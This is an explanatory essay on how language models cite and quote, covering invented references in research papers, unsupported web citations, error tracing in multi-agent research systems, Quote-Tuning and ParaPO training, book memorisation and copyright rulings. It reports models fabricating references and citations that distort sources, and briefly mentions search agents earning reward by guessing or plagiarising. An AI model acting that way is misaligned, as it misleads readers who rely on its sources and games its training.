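A file that contains a court's opinion may also contain a dissent, and the opinion itself often describes arguments that the court rejects. A text search will match sentences from the dissent or the rejected arguments as readily as sentences from the ruling. The search result could include the surrounding paragraph and the name of the judge who wrote it, but someone would still have to read them to tell whether the sentence is part of the ruling.

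Fanar's essay on testimony made a similar mistake, citing 2:282 to show that men and women have equal standing as witnesses. The verse is about witnesses to a debt, and it calls for one man and two women if two men are unavailable. The essay also linked to the wrong verse, 65:2, which is about divorce. If software had inserted the full text of 2:282, the reader could at least have seen that the verse did not support the claim.

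For some false claims about a court decision, there is no relevant passage to quote. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a set of 3,396 claims about court decisions, which models have to label as supported, refuted or not found in the decision. Some of these claims are that the court declined to address a common argument, when the decision never mentions it, so a model has to read the whole decision to reject them.

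A question can also have more than one good answer. Asked which verse makes fasting an obligation, Fanar gave 2:185, which tells believers to fast during Ramadan. The answer key gave 2:183, which says that God has prescribed fasting, so the test counted Fanar's answer as an error. Ziani considers it defensible. Both verses are genuine, and choosing between them is a matter of interpretation.

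## Scholarly references that are invented or do not support the claim

A scholarly reference gives the authors, title, journal and year of another work, often with a DOI, a permanent code for finding it online. Software should copy these details from a database, because rewording them makes the work harder to find. A language model that writes a reference from memory can cite a paper that does not exist. Many such references have appeared in published research since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

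### Counting papers that do not exist

In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The check had three steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them.
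2. A language model removed items that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles. After another search, 1.54% still had no match.
3. The researchers looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers cited the same title.

Some references failed all three steps long before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or gaps in the catalogues. Their share stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues count only the rise as invented references. As a hypothetical example, if 0.5% of references had no match in 2022 and 0.9% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were invented.

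Zhao and colleagues estimated that by August 2025, the share of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Their total for 2025 was 146,932, assuming the trend continued after the data ended in August. Nearly two thirds of the August figure came from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result. They call the total conservative, partly because they count a reference with a real title as real even if its other details are wrong.

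Most affected papers contain only a few of these references. The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. These references were most common in the social sciences and computer science, and more common in papers by small teams and newer authors. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers. Existing checks caught few invented references. An estimated 78.8% passed arXiv's moderation, and 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

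The method cannot show which references a model invented, because a title garbled by a person looks the same as one made up by a model. It also assumes that human and database errors would have continued at their old rate. If the catalogues had become slower to list new papers, for example, the estimate would have been higher. Papers whose wording suggested help from AI had more unmatched references, which makes models the most likely cause of the rise but does not prove that a model invented any particular reference. A person may also have copied an invented reference from someone else's paper. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only as references in other papers, and the third step would accept such a work if several papers cite it.

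In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The letter covers 97.1 million references, so its overall rate is far below 0.27%. This is probably partly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes, and an invented reference may have neither.

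The number of papers with invented references at three major language technology conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, according to figures from Sakai and colleagues cited in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). The share of papers rose from about 0.3% to 2.6%, based on the paper counts in the original study, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026).

Audits can also greatly overstate the problem. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models matched nothing. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the figure. The original software had read the references from PDFs, losing spaces and joining DOIs to the text after them, so genuine references looked false. When İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead, only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were invented.

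Nine of the 13 were "chimeric", meaning they mixed details of real works with false ones. One had the correct identifier of a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that checked only whether the identifier worked would have accepted it. Even an automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

### Why a request for references invites invention

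A famous paper's details appear many times in the training data, so even without a source, a model gives the correct tokens by far the highest probability. For an obscure paper, the model may have learned the usual format and some names and journals from the field, but not which of them belong together. Each token in the reference can then be plausible even though no such paper exists.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure, and checked the results by hand. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 described real papers but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that did not exist. GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. For less-cited papers, it was more likely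 to get the title and first author right than the journal and page numbers.

In a marketing example, GPT-4.1 cited "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", a paper that does not exist. The model combined surnames from one real study, the beginning of the title of another, and the name of a real journal.

Asking for a fixed number of references makes this problem worse. If a user wants exactly eight papers on a subject and the model remembers only three, it has to either admit that it can't provide eight or make up five. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) warns that such prompts can lead a model to produce a correctly formatted list with little basis instead of admitting uncertainty.

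*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten models with and without a request for references. The models gave no references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for them. When the questions did ask, the share of references that software classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. Naser concludes that invention is induced by the prompt rather than intrinsic to the model. That seems only partly right, because the request exposes an existing gap in the model's memory, and anyone who needs references has to ask for them.

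### What happens when the demands change

*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examines 36 academic-style documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. When the prompts set no such requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often. Removing the citation requirements therefore does not make the text reliable, and it gives readers fewer references to check. The sample is small, with an average of nine documents per system.

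A larger test in March 2026, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian), shows which demands do the most harm. The researchers asked four models, without search access, 144 questions about the evidence for various claims. They put each question in five ways and checked the resulting 17,443 references against two databases. The table gives the share that software confirmed as real.

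| Confirmed references (%) | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Five, from a set range of years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Eight, for a survey of the field | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Five, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Eight, with all three conditions | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

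The limit on years did more damage than any other single condition. Nearly all the references were dated within the limit, but the models could meet that condition just by writing a suitable year. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years, which favoured papers that the models had rarely or never seen.

The survey prompt asked for more references, yet Claude Sonnet's share of real ones rose, while the two smaller models got worse. A survey may call for well-known works, which a large model is more likely to remember. Strictness itself therefore seems to matter less than whether the request goes beyond what the model remembers.

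Some of the other references may be real, because the software left 36% to 61% of references unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. When the researchers checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand, they judged 16 to be invented, 4 real and 15 still unclear. Newer models may produce correct references to more papers from memory, but no model can do this for a paper published after its training ended.

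### Looking the reference up

A model with web search can copy a reference or a link from the results, but it may still make one up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems with search did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages. A research agent from Google cited the most addresses, 113 per question, and invented them at the highest rate.

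None of the dead links from four OpenAI models were in the archive, which suggests that the models made up the addresses. If the models had copied them from search results, some of the dead links should have led to pages that once existed.

The share of dead links fell below 1% when three newer models could test each address with a tool and replace those that failed. GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. A safer design would have software insert the address from the search result, much as Anthropic's Citations feature inserts stored sentences, though a working link still shows only that a page exists.

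### Real sources that do not support the claim

Seo and colleagues used a five-level scale and found that 30.6% of web citations distorted their sources. The table applies the scale to the invented Corvexin leaflet (10 mg a day for adults, 5 mg with kidney disease).

| Score | Label | Meaning | Claim citing the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The source backs every claim | Adults without kidney disease take 10 mg a day |
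| 4 | Amplified | The claim leaves out an important qualification | All adults take 10 mg a day |
| 3 | Contradicted | The claim reverses the source or removes its caution | Kidney disease does not affect the dose |
| 2 | Misattributed | The source is only loosely related to the claim | Corvexin can damage the kidneys |
| 1 | Fabricated | The source backs none of the claim | Corvexin prevents strokes |

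The 30.6% includes only scores of 1 and 2, so it leaves out claims that reverse their source, although these could do more harm than claims with an irrelevant citation. Leaving them out probably changes the total little, because most citations either fully supported the claim or did not support it at all.

The failure rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across the ten models. Some of that variation may come from how the researchers selected the text to check. Anthropic's and Google's systems return the passage each citation belongs to, while for the other three companies the researchers took the two sentences around each citation marker.

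Even a fairly low failure rate affects many readers when answers have many citations. Claude Sonnet's citations failed 13.1% of the time, but it gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure.

### Where research agents lose the evidence

Systems that write long research reports often divide the work among several language model agents. Searchers find and summarise web pages, researchers combine the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced citation errors through three such systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026).

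They started with sentences in the final report that needed a citation but whose citations did not support them. They compared each one with the material the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had passed on both the claim and its citations correctly, they checked the agent before it, and so on back to the original page.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of these were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a needed source. The method used to trace errors may exaggerate the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards and stops at the first fault. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

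AI-Q's researcher agent had faults in 70.8% of the sentences tested, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Excerpts copied word for word from a single page had faults in only 3.8% of cases, but their test was easier because the only possible fault was the loss of important context.

Hirsch and colleagues then gave the orchestrator these excerpts in place of the researcher's notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality did not change noticeably. The test covered 50 questions and each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain may be partly due to chance. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information helped about as much.

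The result suggests that agents should pass exact excerpts to one another and leave paraphrasing to the agent that writes the report. Otherwise errors can build up from agent to agent, as they do over repeated edits to a document.

### How often people make the same mistake

Researchers also cite papers that do not support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies of about 32,000 citations in medical writing. Baethge and Jergas call these errors "quotation errors", although most of the citations do not repeat the source's exact words.

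They estimate that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had a major error, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. In one case, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes citations of a paper that was only citing the original research.

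The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all predate ChatGPT, and the error rate did not improve over that period. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave an older estimate of 25.4%, which is still cited. Some of the studies behind it counted errors per reference, although a paper may cite the same reference several times. After adjusting for this, Baethge and Jergas put the error rate in those studies at 17.0%.

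Error rates in other fields are similar. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that rated 81.2% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals as accurate, and another that found errors in 25% of 250 citations in leading science journals.

The major errors are the closest human equivalent to the failures Seo and colleagues counted. The models' average rate of 30.6% is nearly four times the human rate of 8.0%, and even the best model's rate, 12.3%, was higher. But the medical authors were writing about their own field, usually for peer-reviewed journals, while the models were answering questions from internet forums within minutes. A fairer test would have people and models write about the same subjects and have the same judges check their citations.

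The judges would also have to agree on what counts as an error. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested AI models on biomedical citations that people had already labelled, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*. The labellers' agreement on accuracy scored only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best automatic method found 113 of the 220 known errors, so it would miss nearly half of the unsupported claims in a paper whose references were all real.

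## Training a model to quote from memory, or not to

A model working from memory can cite papers that don't exist and invent or alter quotations. Developers can change how often a model repeats text it memorised in training. Quote-Tuning and ParaPO both do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Quote-Tuning makes a model repeat more of Wikipedia, so that readers can check its answers. ParaPO makes a model repeat less of what it memorised, because copying without quotation marks can be plagiarism and may infringe copyright. In both cases the model works closed-book, with no source in its input.

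### Scoring an answer against Wikipedia

To train a model to quote more, developers need a measure of how much it quotes. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, the Johns Hopkins University paper that introduced Quote-Tuning, used a score called QUIP, which Weller and colleagues had devised. It is the share of an answer's 25-character runs that appear somewhere in a trusted collection, in this case Wikipedia:

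$$\text{QUIP} = \frac{\text{25-character runs in the answer that appear in Wikipedia}}{\text{all 25-character runs in the answer}}$$

The runs overlap. The first covers characters 1 to 25, the second covers characters 2 to 26, and so on, so an answer of 100 characters has 76 runs. If Wikipedia contains the whole answer, all 76 match and the score is 100%. If one character in the middle is different, the 25 runs that include it no longer match, which leaves 51 of 76, or 67%. Four wrong characters spaced about 20 apart would reduce the score to zero, even though the other 96 would be right, because every run would include at least one wrong character.

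QUIP therefore penalises small errors heavily, whether or not they change the meaning. A misspelt name lowers the score as much as changing "now" to "not".

It is lenient in another way, since 25 characters is only four or five words. The phrase "one of the greatest basketball players of all time" is 50 characters long and probably appears in many articles, so an answer can score well by using stock phrases. The matching runs can also come from different articles. The software that looks them up stores a compact fingerprint of Wikipedia instead of the text, so it can show whether a run occurs in Wikipedia, but not in which article.

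### Training a model to quote more

Quote-Tuning starts with 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries also used for GopherCite. The model writes several answers to each question, and software calculates their QUIP scores, so nobody has to label the answers. The software then picks two answers of similar length, one of which scores clearly higher, and DPO trains the model to favour that one.

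Zhang and colleagues had the model write both answers rather than use Wikipedia passages as the preferred ones, because a passage seldom fits a question as well as a reply written for it. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. Training did not use the ELI5 questions, which ask for explanations.

| QUIP score (%) | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9 | 26.8 |
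| "According to" prompting | 36.2 | 28.0 |
| Best of 32 answers | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5 | 41.4 |

"According to" prompting, also from Weller and colleagues, adds an instruction to use only information "that can be attributed to Wikipedia". It barely raised the score and made the answers longer. Generating 32 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one worked much better, but it takes far more computing per question. Quote-Tuning did better still with a single answer. It also raised the scores of three other small models, from between 30% and 34% to between 43% and 45%.

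The rise of about 20 points, from 34.9% to 54.5%, is better evidence of quotation than the final score. The original model had no training to quote, and some of its 34.9% must be ordinary phrasing that any writer might use, so a score of 54.5% doesn't mean that more than half of the answer is quotation in the usual sense.

One of the paper's examples asks which basketball player has won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award the most times. The original model named LeBron James, with four, although it credited Bill Russell with five in the same sentence. After Quote-Tuning, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won "a record six times". The QUIP score rose from 3.9% to 60.6%.

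The copied words in the new answer have no quotation marks or citation. The paper highlights them in colour, but someone using the model would see plain text and have to search for each phrase to find out which came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reuse its text but requires credit. QUIP measures only overlap, so the training didn't reward the model for marking what it copied.

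Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, apparently because the model declined to answer more often. Refusals count as truthful but not informative, so they cannot explain the rise in the share of answers that were both.

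The researchers credit the reliability of Wikipedia. That is plausible, but they did not train a second model to copy from a less reliable collection for comparison. GopherCite, which quoted web pages, was no more truthful on these questions than the model it was built on. Quote-Tuning's gain is also modest, and nearly half of the answers still failed. The model lost less than two points on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

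### Training a model to avoid memorised wording

ParaPO, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization, turns the preference around. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, first had to find text that a model had memorised, and then give it something else to favour:

1. They took a million web documents from a public training corpus, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and had it write the next 32.
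2. They compared these 32 tokens with the real continuation and kept the 16,000 passages with the greatest overlap.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrased each passage.
4. DPO trained the original model to favour the paraphrase over the passage.

In an invented example, the memorised passage might include "By using this site, you agree to our terms of service", and the paraphrase "Anyone who visits this website accepts our conditions". The Quote-Tuning pairs described above are answers to particular questions, but this pair has no question, so training lowers the probability of the first wording relative to the second wherever it might come up.

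The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. For web pages and books, the figures are the share of passages that the model continued with more than half of the original words in the right order. For creative writing, they are the share of 11-word runs in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large training corpus. The last column shows how often the model could give the opening of a public-domain book or poem on request, and it is the only column in which a high figure is good.

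| Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Trained to forget the test books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Trained on the paraphrases alone | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

ParaPO cut the copying of books from 15.6% to 1.6%, even though its training passages came from web pages, not those books. The model had evidently learned to avoid memorised wording in general. Training it to forget particular books worked for those books but hardly changed its creative writing. Training on random passages worked much less well than training on memorised ones, probably because the model had no strong tendency to reproduce the random ones.

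But ParaPO also removed nearly all of the model's ability to produce quotations that people might want. Its success rate on these fell from 26.5% to 1.5%, a slightly larger proportional drop than for books. A model uses the same memory whether it includes a line from a poem in a story unprompted or recites the poem on request, and the training pairs didn't distinguish between the two. Another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, kept more of this ability, but its success rate still fell from 31.0% to 12.5%.

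The original figure of 26.5% was already low, and the test was easy to pass. Chen and colleagues compared the first 50 words of each answer with the real text and accepted any answer that had more than half of them in the right order, so a quotation with 20 wrong words could pass.

ParaPO may also make the remaining quotations less exact. In creative writing, the share of five-word runs that matched the corpus barely changed, while the share of 11-word runs that matched fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model starts on a memorised passage and departs from it after several words. That is useful in a short story but would be a serious fault in a quotation, because a reader who recognises the opening is likely to trust the rest.

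### Switching copying on and off

To keep the wanted quotations, Chen and colleagues built a second version in which copying could be switched on or off. They put either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to a model. In each training pair, the preferred text was the original under "Yes" and the paraphrase under "No". They also mixed in ordinary preference data so that the model would keep its other skills.

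They tested this version on Tulu 3 8B, a model built on Llama 3.1 and trained to follow instructions. IFEval measures how well a model obeys explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often its replies are judged better than those of a reference model.

| Tulu 3 8B (%) | Web pages | Creative writing | Requested quotations | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
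| ParaPO, no switch | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| Switch: copying allowed | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |
| Switch: copying not allowed | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |

The model gave requested quotations almost as often as the original model when copying was allowed. It reproduced web pages less than half as often when copying was not allowed, but the quality of its replies fell. Its IFEval score dropped by about six points and its AlpacaEval score by about nine. Without the ordinary preference data, the scores dropped much further, to 53.2% on IFEval and 5.2% on AlpacaEval.

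An instruction alone was much less effective. When Chen and colleagues told the original model not to reproduce its training data, its copying of web pages fell from 19.9% to 16.0%, but its success with requested quotations fell further, from 28.0% to 17.3%.

The switch works for an app that only writes stories, or one that only looks up poems. It doesn't suit a user who wants an original essay that quotes two lines of Tennyson, because that answer needs both settings. The researchers tested only two fixed lines for setting the switch, on models with no more than eight billion parameters. Larger models memorise more, so the results may not apply to them. ParaPO also doesn't stop a model from reusing another story's plot and characters in new words.

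### How much models memorise

Both methods depend on what a model has memorised, which varies greatly from one text to another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models. All 14 models have published parameters, so the researchers could calculate the probability of a model producing a passage directly instead of collecting answers. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and was used by several companies for training.

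The researchers moved through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step, they took 50 tokens of the book as the input and calculated the probability that the model would write the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which is very high for an exact passage of this length. A model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

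To test whether chance could explain such matches, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had odds of about one in ten quadrillion.

The amount memorised varies widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book, and the researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book. The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. It shows how much of each book lies in passages that the model would reproduce exactly with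 at least the given probability.

| Share of the book (%) | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Llama 1 and Pythia had also trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data is a weak predictor of whether a model can recite it. Model size matters, and the number of copies and excerpts elsewhere in the data most likely does too. Niimi found the same pattern with references, which GPT-4.1 reproduced accurately only for very well-known papers.

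The last column matters most to someone who wants a quotation. Less than half of *Harry Potter* is in passages that the best of these models would get exactly right at least half the time, even when given the preceding 50 tokens. These figures assume that software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Always taking the most likely token gives better results, but still not perfect ones. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reprints a page of the generated book with the differences from the original marked. The two are almost identical, but in one line of dialogue one version has "Mum" and the other "Mom". The model may have mixed up the American and British editions, which differ in such words.

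Cooper wrote this note in September 2026 to correct a much larger claim in the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which had reported that modified versions of leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper objects that the figure counts any match of five words or more and combines matches from a hundred attempts at each excerpt. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by accident. The usual minimum in this research is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

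The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, with names and phrases from the book, so a model could have rebuilt some sentences without remembering them. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had memorised between 20% and 51% of the book, although no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

Cooper is defending a rival method, but the objection is sound. It is also consistent with commercial models memorising books. Some of the matching passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* were hundreds of words long, and Cooper accepts these as genuine. Other work has found that some leading commercial models memorise large amounts of copyrighted text.

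The same objection applies to QUIP scores, since a run of 25 characters is no longer than the matches that Cooper rejects. A high score shows that much of an answer's wording also occurs in Wikipedia, but not that the model remembered a particular article, which matters if the aim is to credit a source.

### Whether a memorised text is a copy in law

Courts have to decide both whether a model infringes copyright when it writes out memorised text and whether the model contains an infringing copy before anyone asks for the text. The second question has larger consequences because courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which, as Cooper and colleagues point out, could include the model.

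In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had found that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos", sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. The court held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model, because a simple request was enough to make ChatGPT reproduce them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It rejected OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT only strings together likely words.

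European law lets companies copy works to analyse large amounts of text and data, unless the owner objects. The court decided that this exception covers collecting the training data but not memorising works in the model. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output because the requests were simple. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages.

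The court dismissed one part of GEMA's case, the claim that ChatGPT breached the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a company whose software generates music. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction that the exception does not cover. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court reached this view even though the works were stored only as probabilities, which it compared to the compression of music in an MP3 file.

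Neither ruling is final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the OpenAI case is before the Munich appeal court. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that a UK court has taken the opposite view of whether a model contains copies, in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

The EU's Court of Justice may not clarify the law in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot, although the Munich court expected it to. On 3 November 2026, the EU court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), called the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, since nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, he nevertheless considers that training involves acts of reproduction.

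The part of the opinion that bears on the case itself concerns articles that a chatbot retrieves while answering. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the opinion found that reusing these articles may infringe press publishers' rights. An open-book system that copies from a fetched page therefore has legal risks of its own. The opinion is not binding, and the judges had yet to rule when EconoTimes published *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) that day.

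US courts have focused on whether training is fair use, an exception for certain unlicensed uses. The first two decisions on language models held that it can be, with significant limits. In one of them, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, and other authors lost. The judge said that evidence of harm to the market for books could count against fair use, but that the plaintiffs had not shown such harm. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues would have helped some authors far more than others, because a model may have memorised one author's book completely and another's hardly at all. The measurements weaken the claim that models never store copies of books, but this variation also makes it harder for one lawsuit to represent all authors.

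On the Munich court's view, ParaPO would solve only half of the problem. It makes a model less likely to write out memorised text, but the version with the switch can still recite poems when copying is allowed, so it must still contain them. The training would make a case harder to prove, since the court inferred what the model contained from its output. Using Quote-Tuning on copyrighted books would increase the legal risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the method only with trusted public sources such as Wikipedia.

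### When recall is good enough

A model is most likely to recall a text correctly if the same wording appears many times in its training data. The models that Cooper and colleagues tested included Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce passages that Ta-Nehisi Coates quotes in a book of essays, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, but not Coates's own sentences.

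Short quotations are also safer than long ones, because every extra token is another chance to go wrong.

Even if a quotation appears often in the training data, a model may not quote it correctly, because people repeat misquotations too. Nobody in the film *Casablanca* says "Play it again, Sam", though many people remember the line that way. The training data may contain the wrong version more often than the right one, and the model would then give the wrong one with confidence. A model can also blend two editions or translations of a text into a version that nobody published.

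A user can get some warning that a quotation is wrong by asking for it several times in separate conversations. If the wording changes, at most one version matches a given edition. If it stays the same, the model has probably memorised that wording, though it could be a popular misquotation. Users can't see whether the developer has trained the model to avoid memorised wording, and such training might make the model change the wording of a text it knows.

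A model can quote a famous line from memory in a conversation or a toast, where a wrong word does little harm. It needs the source for a contract, a court opinion, a dose or anything attributed to a living person. Most of these texts are not famous enough for a model to have memorised, and some change after its training ends. A half-remembered quotation can still help someone find the source, since searching for a few of its words often leads to the original.

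## Rewarding quotation without rewarding plagiarism

Quote-Tuning trains a model to copy more and ParaPO trains it to copy less, but neither rewards it for crediting what it copies. Some developers now reward citations when training search agents, which look things up over many steps before they answer. Two methods from 2026, CaRR and MedAgent-R1, check that cited sources support an agent's claims. A third, ATTRICITE, trains an agent to find the right paper to cite. None of the three checks for quotation marks around copied words, so an agent could earn full reward while presenting other people's sentences as its own.

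### Plagiarism and infringement

Plagiarism is a failure to give credit, while copyright infringement is the use of protected work without permission or a legal exception. A website that posts a chapter of a new novel under the author's name has probably infringed the copyright, but it has not plagiarised the novel. A student who hands in a page of Darwin as their own work has committed only plagiarism, because the copyright ran out long ago.

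Plagiarism also covers ideas, which copyright does not protect. Thoroughly paraphrasing someone's theory without citing it can be legal and still be plagiarism.

A training reward can target plagiarism much more directly than copyright infringement. Software can look for missing credit by comparing an answer with the pages the agent read. Whether a copy infringes depends on things that are mostly not in the text, such as who owns the work, how much of it the answer uses, for what purpose and in which country.

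### CaRR: credit for the evidence as well as the answer

Developers usually train search agents with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An agent can earn this reward by guessing, or by checking one clue in a question and ignoring the rest. Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) adds credit for the evidence. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents with CaRR on 2,234 artificial questions, each built from a chain of linked facts.

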